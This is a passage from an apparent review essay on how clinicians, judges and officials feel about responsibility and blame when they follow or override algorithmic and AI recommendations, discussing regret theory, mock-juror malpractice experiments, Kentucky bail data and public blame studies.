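Norm theory and the default explanation make different predictions when acting is normal. *At Least I Tried* reports that people associate less regret with acting when something signals a need for change, such as a new target at work. But inaction became more regrettable than action in only one of three scenarios with such a signal. Normality therefore seems to explain some of the extra regret about acting, but perhaps not all of it.

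Another possibility is that professionals who follow a recommendation can attribute part of any resulting harm to the software. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could do a task themselves or delegate it, and other participants then adjusted their pay. After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine received more favorable pay adjustments than those who had done the task themselves. Delegating to another person did not have this effect. However, someone who delegates gives up the decision, whereas a radiologist who follows advice still makes it.

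If this explanation is right, people should feel less responsible for following advice only when the advice made a difference. A radiologist who had already recorded the same reading before seeing the software's answer should feel just as responsible for it. People who do feel less responsible should also see the software as more responsible. But in the drone study, Faas and colleagues found that limiting supervisors' choices didn't change how responsible they rated the AI and its developer. This counts against a simple transfer of responsibility, though limiting someone's choices isn't quite the same as advising them.

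Having to state a reason could also make professionals feel more responsible for an override. Virginia's pretrial officers must justify departing from a recommendation but needn't explain why they followed one. Writing a justification may make officers think harder, and it gives other people something to criticise later. In Kahneman and Miller's account, someone answering a "why" question has to work out what the questioner considers normal. A professional asked "Why did you override it?" may therefore infer that following the recommendation was normal, which could add to the sense of responsibility for overriding it.

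Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but the test would be easy. If professionals feel more responsible for overriding a recommendation because they have to give reasons, the difference should shrink when they have to write an equally long justification for following one.

Finally, an override may feel more responsible because it expresses the professional's own judgment. Attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour, suggests that onlookers see a choice as more personal when someone makes it despite pressure to do otherwise. Martin and Cushman (2016) provide some support for this. They found that when someone does the right thing and accidentally causes harm, people punish that person more if the choice was free than if it was forced. This was because they thought the person who chose freely had done more to cause the harm, not because they thought that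 person had intended it.

That result makes it harder to separate the own-judgment and second-cause explanations, because freedom seems to matter partly by making someone look like more of a cause. Studying overrides that don't express the person's judgment would help. For example, a judge might reject a recommendation for drug treatment only because the county has no programme. If the own-judgment explanation is right, she should feel less responsible for that sentence than for one she chose because she thought the recommendation was wrong.

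### When following feels worse

Following bad advice can also feel worse than making one's own mistake, particularly for someone who knew better. *Kicking Yourself* (2025) reports that people who compare the options side by side expect to feel less culpable if they follow someone else's opinion and things go wrong. But according to Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, people who had actually followed bad advice felt more culpable than those who had made a poor decision on their own. They thought about how they could have ignored the advice and won a better prize.

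In two studies in *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Advice Taking*, participants expected to regret a mistake more if they had followed advice than if they had ignored it. Those who expected a larger difference in regret were less receptive to advice.

For a professional, following the software can look like failing to do the job, which worried the senior nurse in the British interview study. Courts have also punished people who relied on AI without checking. The introduction to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* describes a judge recommending a $15,000 fine for an attorney who used AI tools and submitted documents containing false information. Such cases don't show how responsible the lawyers themselves felt.

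These findings count against the own-judgment explanation. If that explanation is right, a radiologist who reports a bleed only because the software flagged one should feel less responsible when the report is wrong, but the advice studies suggest she might blame herself more.

Norm theory can explain both results. A radiologist who considers it normal to agree with the software will imagine having followed it, while one who considers it normal to trust her own eyes will imagine having overridden it. This flexibility is a weakness unless researchers find out in advance what each radiologist considers normal.

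How researchers make the comparison may also affect the answer. The evaluators in the punishment experiment judged every combination of advice and behaviour, and Kahneman and Miller's respondents compared two people side by side. *Kicking Yourself* gives some reason to doubt that such comparisons reflect how someone feels after making only one of the choices.

### The head scan in four cells

The explanations make different predictions about the radiologist reading a head scan for a bleed. Suppose she forms her own view of every scan and writes each report from scratch. She usually agrees with the software and has to give a reason only when she overrides it. After learning whether the patient had a bleed, she rates how answerable she feels for the report.

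The table compares each rating with the one she would give if she had read the scan alone and the result had been the same. It applies the explanations to her own feelings, although some of the evidence for these explanations comes from onlookers.

| Explanation | Follow, good outcome | Follow, bad outcome | Override, good outcome | Override, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting against a default | Same | Same | Same | Same |
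| Departing from the normal | Same | Same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| A second cause | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
| Having to state a reason | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Expressing one's own judgment | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |

The default explanation predicts no difference because she has to write a report whatever she decides. If the software drafted a report for her to edit, overriding would mean changing the draft, so both of her override ratings should rise.

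Only the second-cause explanation predicts that she will feel less responsible after following advice than after reading alone. Testing this requires a group that reads without software, because if a study compares only following and overriding, a gap in felt responsibility could come from relief at following or discomfort at overriding.

Cases with good outcomes can help distinguish the norm explanation from the last two in the table. The "if only" thoughts behind the norm explanation should matter most when the patient is harmed, whereas a clinician who has written down a reason, or who feels the decision is her own, should still feel answerable when an override turns out to be right. Requiring a reason for every report, whether she follows or overrides the recommendation, would separate those last two explanations. If giving a reason is what makes her feel more responsible, the difference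 in felt responsibility between following and overriding should disappear, but if overriding expresses her judgment more strongly, some of the difference should remain.

The clinician also knew different things before each bad outcome. If she missed a bleed after an override, she might feel worse simply because the software had warned her. Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge the same problem in their study, where the advice was always wrong when people followed it and right when they rejected it.

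A fairer comparison would make the advice wrong in both cases. For example, the software could suggest a tumour when the patient has an abscess. One radiologist accepts that diagnosis, while another rejects it and reports a stroke. If the radiologist who rejected the advice still feels more responsible, ignoring correct advice can't be the reason.

For a counter-case, suppose that the software falsely flags a bleed, and the radiologist sees none but reports one anyway because she doesn't want to contradict it. The patient actually has a blocked artery, and the doctors withhold the clot-dissolving drug that might have prevented permanent damage. The second-cause and own-judgment explanations both predict that she will feel less responsible than if she had misread the scan without the software. If she feels more responsible, failing to use her own judgment probably weighs more heavily on her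 than the software's share in the mistake.

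## Liability worries and how clinicians are in fact judged

Clinicians worry that patients will sue them for ignoring AI or for trusting it. A radiologist may report a bleed she doesn't see because the software flagged one and she fears a lawsuit. In experiments, mock jurors are harder on clinicians who reject correct AI advice than on clinicians who accept wrong advice. Courts have decided too few such cases to show whether real verdicts follow the same pattern.

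### What clinicians worry about

Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British professionals, mostly general practitioners, about a planned AI tool for patients with several long-term conditions. Three worried about the legal consequences of not following the tool's recommendation. Two others saw a legal benefit, or a possible one, because the tool could document the reasons for a choice of treatment.

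These counts include only people who discussed the subject, so they don't show that everyone else was unconcerned. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the worry about not following AI with a GP's comment that is mostly about following it. He said he would feel comfortable only if "the tech company takes liability if it gets it wrong".

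For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors discussed imagined cases in 2022, including one in which software flags patients at risk of suicide. One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, sensing no immediate danger, and then learning that the patient had died by suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability.

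Fear of lawsuits isn't specific to AI. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of the US-based Society of Breast Imaging in which this fear was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52 percent of respondents. AI adds a new way for a decision to look bad afterwards. About a third of the teleradiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues in 2026 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI.

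Doctors are right to expect that many people would hold them liable. In an American survey published in 2021, 66 percent of the public and 57 percent of physicians thought physicians should be responsible for errors in care delivered with AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor or the health care organisation liable (44 percent compared with 33 for the vendor, and 29 percent compared with 23 for the organisation). The physicians' figures add up to 130 percent, so some must have chosen more than one party.

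### Four models of liability

Legal scholars expected that doctors could face more liability for following AI advice than for rejecting it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) introduced the cancer case that later experiments used. As Tobia and colleagues summarise the argument, malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who accepts a personalised recommendation for nonstandard treatment takes on more legal risk.

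Liability for departing from standard practice could make doctors too cautious. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) reason in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that doctors who face it will tend to reject surprising AI advice, even when it is correct. If the law instead shields doctors who use AI, they will rely on it more, even when its advice is surprising.

Tobia and colleagues ran an experiment on the dispute, comparing four models of how people might judge a doctor. In their vignette, the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and the nonstandard dose is 4,500 mg. A doctor who rejects the hospital system's recommendation gives the other dose, so rejecting standard advice means giving the patient five times the usual amount.

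| Model | What makes the doctor look reasonable | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | Accepting the recommendation | Doctors who accept do better than doctors who reject, whatever the dose |
| Follow standard care | Giving the standard dose | Doctors who give the standard dose do better, whatever the AI recommended |
| Follow both | Accepting the recommendation and giving the standard dose | Accepting standard advice looks best and rejecting it looks worst, with both responses to nonstandard advice in between |
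| Discretionary | Neither | All four doctors do about equally well |

Only the second model matches the 2019 account of current law. If that model is right, a doctor who receives nonstandard advice should be safer rejecting it.

### How jurors and doctors rated the decision

Participants imagined deciding a malpractice case and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision as the doctor in the case. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher number means that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

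| Respondents | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale.)

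All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the advice was nonstandard, the 2020 respondents slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and the doctor's choice made no clear difference in the three later samples. So, contrary to the second model's prediction, rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose didn't protect the doctor.

Both papers conclude that people follow the third model, in which the AI's advice and standard care both count. The evidence for this is good among American adults. The 2020 ratings didn't split into two clusters, as they might have if the average combined one group that cared only about the AI's advice with another that cared only about standard care. When asked directly, 77 percent of respondents gave both factors at least moderate importance.

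The conclusion is less secure for the German physicians. The third model predicts a larger penalty for rejecting advice when the advice is standard, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The physicians rated the two doctors who accepted advice almost identically, which also fits the first model. With only 248 physicians, the study can't reliably distinguish between the first and third models.

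Tacconelli and colleagues also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent. They count two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.7 points for the German physicians. But the physicians' penalty for rejecting standard advice was also about 0.7 points, and the researchers treat that penalty as meaningful. "Equivalent" is therefore too strong a description of the physicians' ratings, which showed no clear difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice.

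The replication also found a much smaller penalty among Americans for rejecting standard advice, 0.7 points in 2023 compared with 1.9 in the original 2020 study. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The smaller penalty does not support that prediction, though the two studies recruited people differently and worded the question slightly differently.

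A low rating also falls short of a finding of liability. Respondents rated rejecting advice as less reasonable, but most did not condemn the doctor for it. In the later samples, every average was above the midpoint of 4, so even the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose seemed reasonable on the whole. The German physicians were the most lenient.

### Being right matters too

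The ratings compare decisions in cases where the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's total legal risk also depends on how likely the harm was.

Suppose a doctor whose patient is injured has a 40 percent chance of being liable if they accepted standard advice and a 60 percent chance if they rejected it. If accepting the advice carries a 10 percent risk of injury, the doctor's overall risk of liability is 4 percent. If the advice is bad and rejecting it cuts the risk of injury to 5 percent, the overall risk falls to 3 percent. With these invented figures, rejecting the advice is legally safer whenever it reduces the risk of injury by more than a third.

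So the experiments don't show that doctors should accept advice they believe is wrong, even if they care only about lawsuits. A doctor who is very confident that the AI has made a mistake may protect both the patient and herself by overriding it. But she has to trust her own judgment without knowing the outcome, which jurors will know when they judge her.

The design also makes rejection look worse because the AI was wrong in the scenarios where the doctor accepted its advice and, according to Tobia and colleagues, right in those where the doctor rejected it. This has little to do with disobedience, since a person who ignored a correct warning from a colleague might well get the same low rating.

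The chemotherapy experiments also didn't include a doctor who had no AI, so they can't show whether accepting advice protects a doctor from liability or rejecting it exposes her to it. The radiology experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues do include such a doctor.

### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

Bernstein's team published the first of these experiments, which had more than 1,300 participants, in 2025. According to Brown University, besides the missed brain bleed it included a case in which the radiologist overlooked an abnormality in the chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether there was an AI, whether it had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

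In the brain case, the share siding with the patient rose from about 56 percent without AI to nearly three-quarters when the AI had correctly found the bleed, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was about 6 points lower than without AI. That difference could easily be chance, since each version would have had only about 260 people even if every participant had judged both cases.

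A correct AI result therefore hurt the radiologist who had missed the bleed, but an AI that made the same mistake gave her little protection unless jurors knew how often it wrongly clears a scan. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think of AI as "magic". On that view, an error rate helps the radiologist by reminding jurors that a bleed can be hard to detect even for good software.

The 2026 experiment looked at what the radiologist had done before she disagreed with the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that jurors learned, before reading the case, that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

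Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74 of 140 jurors (53 percent) sided with the patient after two readings, compared with 106 of 142 (75 percent) after one. With groups this size, the 22-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. In the earlier experiment, 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty, though this comparison between two separate experiments is rough.

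The reason two readings help isn't clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look as if the radiologist passively deferred to the AI. The second suggestion doesn't fit the case, because the radiologist who did a single reading rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that a first reading without AI showed she had formed her own opinion.

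Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a case in which the radiologist reads the scan twice but sees the AI's result both times. If jurors are just as lenient with her, the number of readings matters more than their order. The answer would be useful to hospitals because a second reading takes time, and many hospitals buy AI to save time. If order matters more, a brief note of the radiologist's first impression might be enough.

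The experiment also leaves out the case in which the AI misses the bleed. Jurors might think a radiologist who had read that scan twice was careful, or they might wonder how she could miss the bleed both times.

Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird thinks the penalty could discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI*. Radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study described the same incentive when they said they would feel compelled to follow up doubtful findings. This incentive could lead to unnecessary scans even if no patient sues.

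### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Many ethicists think this arrangement is unfair to clinicians. Smith and colleagues describe clinicians who take the blame for faulty software as a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The "liability sink" argument is similar but concerns the law. When software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, the clinician makes the final decision, so the law treats it as hers. A patient can blame her for missing a mistake in bad advice or for ignoring good advice, while the developer can reply that its product only advised her. Liability then falls on the clinician, although she didn't build the software, may not have chosen it and often can't inspect how it works.

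A 2020 review, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, gives this some support. It reported that courts in general had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for health care AI. The review is now old, and reluctance in a handful of early disputes would not show how courts will treat today's systems.

One reply is that clinicians do contribute to the harm. A radiologist who could have looked again at a flagged scan bears some of the responsibility, and holding her liable may also give her a reason to check. This argument is strongest when she had the time and information to catch the error, and much weaker when the software is opaque and the hospital expects her to read scans faster because she has it.

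The experiments also suggest that how much blame clinicians face depends on how they respond to the AI. Respondents were fairly forgiving of doctors who accepted wrong advice, and the German physicians rated them about 6 out of 7. In the bleed case, jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who agreed with a mistaken AI than on one who had worked without AI. If clinicians do absorb liability, they seem to do so mainly when they override AI that was right.

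However, this doesn't disprove the crumple-zone argument. The participants judged the doctor's conduct and didn't divide responsibility among the doctor, hospital and developer. A juror who thought the developer was mostly at fault could not say so in the main rating. A better test would let jurors assign damages to all three and measure whether adding the developer reduces the doctor's share.

A third reply is that employers usually pay the damages. But a clinician may still lose her reputation or spend years answering questions about one patient, so much of the worry remains.

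Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them. They argue that medical AI can perform very differently from one place to another, which ordinary malpractice rules handle badly. A hospital is better placed than a single radiologist to notice that the software does worse on its own patients. Price and Cohen add that hospitals must have access to information about how a system performs, since a hospital without it would itself be blamed for failures it had little control over.

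*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021) lists other options, including insurance, a changed standard of care, special or no-fault systems for deciding claims, and indemnification, in which another party, such as the vendor, agrees to cover the clinician's losses. Indemnification is close to what the British GP wanted. These proposals change who pays and might make clinicians less afraid of overriding AI, but none directly changes whether a doctor feels answerable for the patient.

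### From mock verdicts to courts

Although 53 percent of individuals side with a patient in mock verdicts, patients wouldn't necessarily win 53 percent of trials. Each mock verdict is one person's answer to a short text. Jurors in a real American trial would hear experts hired by each side argue about whether a careful doctor should have followed the AI, and would then discuss the case with one another.

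The studies also leave out questions that lawyers would dispute. In the chemotherapy case, participants were told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. In a real claim about a missed bleed, the defence might argue that the patient would have suffered brain damage anyway. Tacconelli and colleagues kept only about half of their American participants, partly because many failed attention checks, but courts don't test whether jurors are following the evidence. The exclusions may matter little, since the 2020 results held up when the researchers included the people they had excluded.

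German courts rely less on lay opinion. The judge usually appoints an independent medical expert and often follows that expert's view on whether the doctor met the standard of care. The German physicians' ratings are therefore more relevant than those of German adults, but the physicians were volunteers from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

The mock cases are otherwise realistic, since missed diagnoses and serious harm are common in radiology claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases from the United States and elsewhere over 30 years. In that analysis, 71 percent of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error and 64 percent a severe outcome, and the average payment in recent radiology cases was about $344,000. The analysis wasn't about AI, so it can't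 show whether ignoring an AI flag makes a claim more expensive.

Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Mock verdicts can still be informative, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. If lawyers believe jurors will punish a radiologist for ignoring an algorithm's correct flag, the patient can ask for more money, whether or not they are right.

Decided cases would be better evidence, but there are very few because medical AI is fairly new and most injury claims never produce a written opinion. Price, Gerke and Cohen describe explicit legal consideration of the subject as "relatively scarce" in *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using vignettes.

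The experiments also assume that the hospital had adopted the AI and used it routinely, so they provide little evidence about the German trainees who consult free chatbots on their own phones. A court might not excuse a bad decision because a clinician relied on an unapproved app, and it might not fault a clinician for ignoring the app's answer.

These experiments offer even less guidance to the family doctor who worried about the suicide flag, because they were about chemotherapy and scans. The 2026 radiology result gives some reason to think that recording an assessment of the patient before looking at the flag would help in court. But a patient's risk of suicide can change within a day, unlike a scan between readings, and a jury would have to decide how much the doctor could have known.

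## Recommendations as protection from blame in courts and public agencies

People normally cannot sue an American judge over a bail decision, so a judge who releases a dangerous defendant has more to fear from newspapers, political opponents and voters than from a lawsuit. Some legal scholars think this fear leads judges to follow algorithms even when they doubt them, because they expect to be able to deflect blame by citing the recommendation if the decision ends badly.

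### The argument in steps

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy quote a version of the argument by the legal scholar Harry Surden. It has four steps:

1. A tool gives a defendant a high risk score, and the score goes on the record.
2. If the judge releases the defendant and he commits a crime, critics can point to a seemingly precise number that she chose to override.
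3. If she follows the tool, she can cite the same number to justify her decision.
4. A judge who wants to avoid criticism is therefore safer following the tool, whatever she thinks of the score.

The argument claims both that overriding a recommendation attracts extra blame and that following one protects against blame. Surden's example mainly supports the first claim. A judge who detains a high-scoring defendant has little need for protection, because a defendant in jail can't commit a crime that would embarrass her. She needs it when she follows a recommendation to release a defendant who is then rearrested.

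There are three separate questions here: whether officials expect recommendations to protect them from blame, whether they act as if they were protected, and whether the public actually blames them less. A judge might follow a recommendation to avoid blame and then find that voters blame her just as much.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

The best evidence on how judges act comes from a Kentucky law of June 2011, which recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

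Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Officers had been allowed to mention the defendant's risk level before the law took effect, and the law required them to do so. The law's new recommendations did not cover high-risk defendants, and a judge could override a recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

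The legislature wanted judges to grant lenient bail, meaning release without a payment, much more often. About 90 percent of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 31 percent of those cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14.

Albright compares two models of the judge. In both, money bail costs the judge something if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. Lenient bail costs her something if the defendant misses court or is rearrested, because everyone can then see a mistake. She therefore requires money when:

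**chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone**

In one model, a recommendation affects judges' decisions only by giving them information about risk. Kentucky judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so under this model the new recommendation should not have changed their decisions. In the other model, a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a visible mistake from the judge to the legislature. Judges should then become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk defendants as before.

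Suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and that the judge gives a visible mistake five times the weight of a detention. Requiring money bail then counts as half a detention on average, so she requires it from anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of misconduct. If the recommendation reduces the weight of a mistake to four times that of a detention, her limit rises to 12.5 percent. She now releases some defendants from whom she would have required money, even though her estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

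Albright tested the models on about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013 (one of the paper's tables gives 142,466). She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that change could have altered the mix of defendants.

She first compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, before and after the law. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for the low- and moderate-risk group, an increase of roughly 50%, with no similar rise for the high-risk group.

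The other comparison concerns defendants close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate-risk and one with 14 as high-risk, although their predicted risks were very similar. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, perhaps because of the "moderate" label or because fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points equals about 40 percent of the rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off, which was 16 percent.

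Some of that increase could have come from the score, since the law also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional. To account for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results imply that judges had used risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After correcting for the other 20 percent, the paper's main finding is that the recommendation increased lenient bail in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. Albright's March 2024 version put the increase at 50 percent, a figure that Ozer and colleagues repeat.

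The range of 30 to 40 percent understates the uncertainty. It was calculated as if each estimate were exact, although there were less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used risk levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk, yet lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This makes it less likely that the label changed decisions mainly by giving judges new information about risk.

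A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This finding about Kentucky and Albright's could both be right, because Albright measured whether judges required money, not whether defendants stayed in jail. Some defendants who got lenient bail could have paid for their release anyway.

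### Why the judges became more lenient

The Kentucky results count against the model in which recommendations only provide information. They are weaker evidence that recommendations protect judges from blame, because the court records don't measure how exposed to blame the judges felt. Albright assumes that the harm to judges is reputational and infers from their decisions that it decreased.

Her descriptions of the mechanism have also varied. The 2024 abstract mentions "reputational cover", and the 2025 abstract mentions reduced "liability", by which she means exposure to blame rather than to lawsuits. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for the paper mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions". That is the safest wording, because judges acted as though leniency had fewer drawbacks than before, but the data don't show why.

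Judges might have had other reasons. A judge might have thought elected lawmakers were entitled to a say in who pays bail. She might have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, even a two-word one. Or she might have felt less guilty about a crime committed by someone she had released on the legislature's recommendation, even if she expected the public to blame her just as much. Each of these would make judges more lenient only towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, which is the pattern Albright found.

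In Albright's model, the "cost of a visible mistake" could include guilt as well as bad publicity. If a recommendation reduces that cost, the judge may fear blame from others less, or she may feel less responsible herself. The second possibility matters most for the study of felt responsibility.

In one of Albright's anecdotes, judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. They were trying to shift blame, but to a binding law rather than a recommendation. In another, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. The Milwaukee case shows that critics sometimes use a score in the way Surden describes, but not how often they do.

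Recommendations also seem to matter to unelected officials. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of that recommendation may not explain the whole fall. If immigration officers were avoiding blame, it was presumably from their superiors.

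### Judges before an election

If fear of blame affects how judges use recommendations, the effect should be larger when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of missed court appearances and rearrest changed little.

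Greater trust in the algorithm alone probably doesn't explain the timing, because it would have given the judges no reason to stop following the algorithm after the election. The timing fits Surden's claim that releasing a high-scoring defendant is politically dangerous. But judges seeking votes might also detain more people who look dangerous, whether or not an algorithm recommends it. Recommendations to release would help separate the two explanations, because before an election a judge who wants the algorithm's protection should follow them more often too, while a judge who wants to look tough should follow them less often.

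According to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, 87 percent of the roughly 10,000 state trial and appellate judges in the United States face voters at some point, but many never face an opponent. When judges on a state's highest court seek another term, 18 states ask voters only whether to keep them, and five hold partisan elections. The finding about competitive partisan elections may not apply to judges under less electoral pressure.

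Fear of blame might also explain why judges become harsher after a widely reported crime, since Albright suggests that such a crime makes leniency riskier for them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the few judges who overrode the algorithm's recommendations well were less likely than the others to overreact to such crimes. The judges who override badly may therefore be those who worry most about criticism, but the evidence is only suggestive.

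### Whether the public grants protection

Ozer and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame, using a short story about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the defendant then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

In the first study, 2,765 American adults each read one of seven versions. The judge chose probation in all of them, either alone or after advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice recommended either probation or prison, so the judge either followed it or overrode it. Because only the advice differed between versions, this is a good way to test its effect. The second study, with 1,423 people, kept only the three versions in the table.

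| The judge | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Decided alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| Followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation | Blame higher by 9 percent of the scale | No clear difference |
| Overrode the algorithm's advice to imprison | Blame higher by 6 percent of the scale | No clear difference |

Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame in either study. The increases in the first study were small, less than one point on the 10-point scale, and the judge who followed the advice didn't get clearly more or less blame than the one who overrode it. Whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both also made no clear difference.

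The second study found no protection from blame, but there may still be some. If its groups were about equal in size, the study had a good chance of detecting a reduction in blame of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so any protection is probably small, at least among people who read a story like the one it used.

Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. As in the drone study, asking respondents to divide a fixed number of blame points between the judge and the algorithm would have hidden this.

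In the second study, some respondents seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up her duty to use her own judgment, and they blamed her more for it. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this perception accounts for about 66 percent of the effect of following the advice, but the whole effect was only about 2.6 percent of the scale and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

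Respondents' trust in experts made a bigger difference. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33 percent more than those with the least. Surden's prediction about overriding may therefore hold for some voters, although most people in the sample didn't trust experts enough for an override to make them blame the judge more.

These results differ from the malpractice experiments, in which mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist when AI had found the bleed she missed. This may be because a bleed is already there to be seen, whereas a risk score is a guess about what someone will do. One respondent commented that judges "hold the office", and people may also expect judges to rely on their own judgment more than they expect radiologists to.

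The story covers only a lenient decision that ends in a death, so it can't show whether people would blame a judge less for jailing a harmless person if an algorithm had recommended it. Ozer and colleagues also warn that the version without advice was worded differently from the others, which might have affected the ratings.

### What officials in one county talked about

Researchers have to talk to officials to find out whether they expect protection from blame. *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) draws on six interviews about Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. The county's courts use COMPAS, a commercial 137-question tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The results inform plea bargains, probation and treatment.

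Nobody Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed gave protection from blame as a reason for following the tool, although political scientists have long listed formulas and computer programs among the ways officials limit their responsibility for unpopular decisions. The interviewees mostly said the tool made them less uncertain. One compared deciding without it to throwing darts, and said that someone who had used all the available information could decide with "a clear conscience".

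That remark is closer to felt responsibility than to protection from blame, because it is about how the official feels, not what critics might say. But a clear conscience, like the German trainees' relief, doesn't mean the official feels less responsible.

According to one interviewee, when lawyers now bring a plea agreement to a judge, the first question is whether there is a COMPAS assessment, and a lawyer without one had "better have a reason". So an official in Eau Claire may be more open to blame for not consulting the tool than for disagreeing with it.

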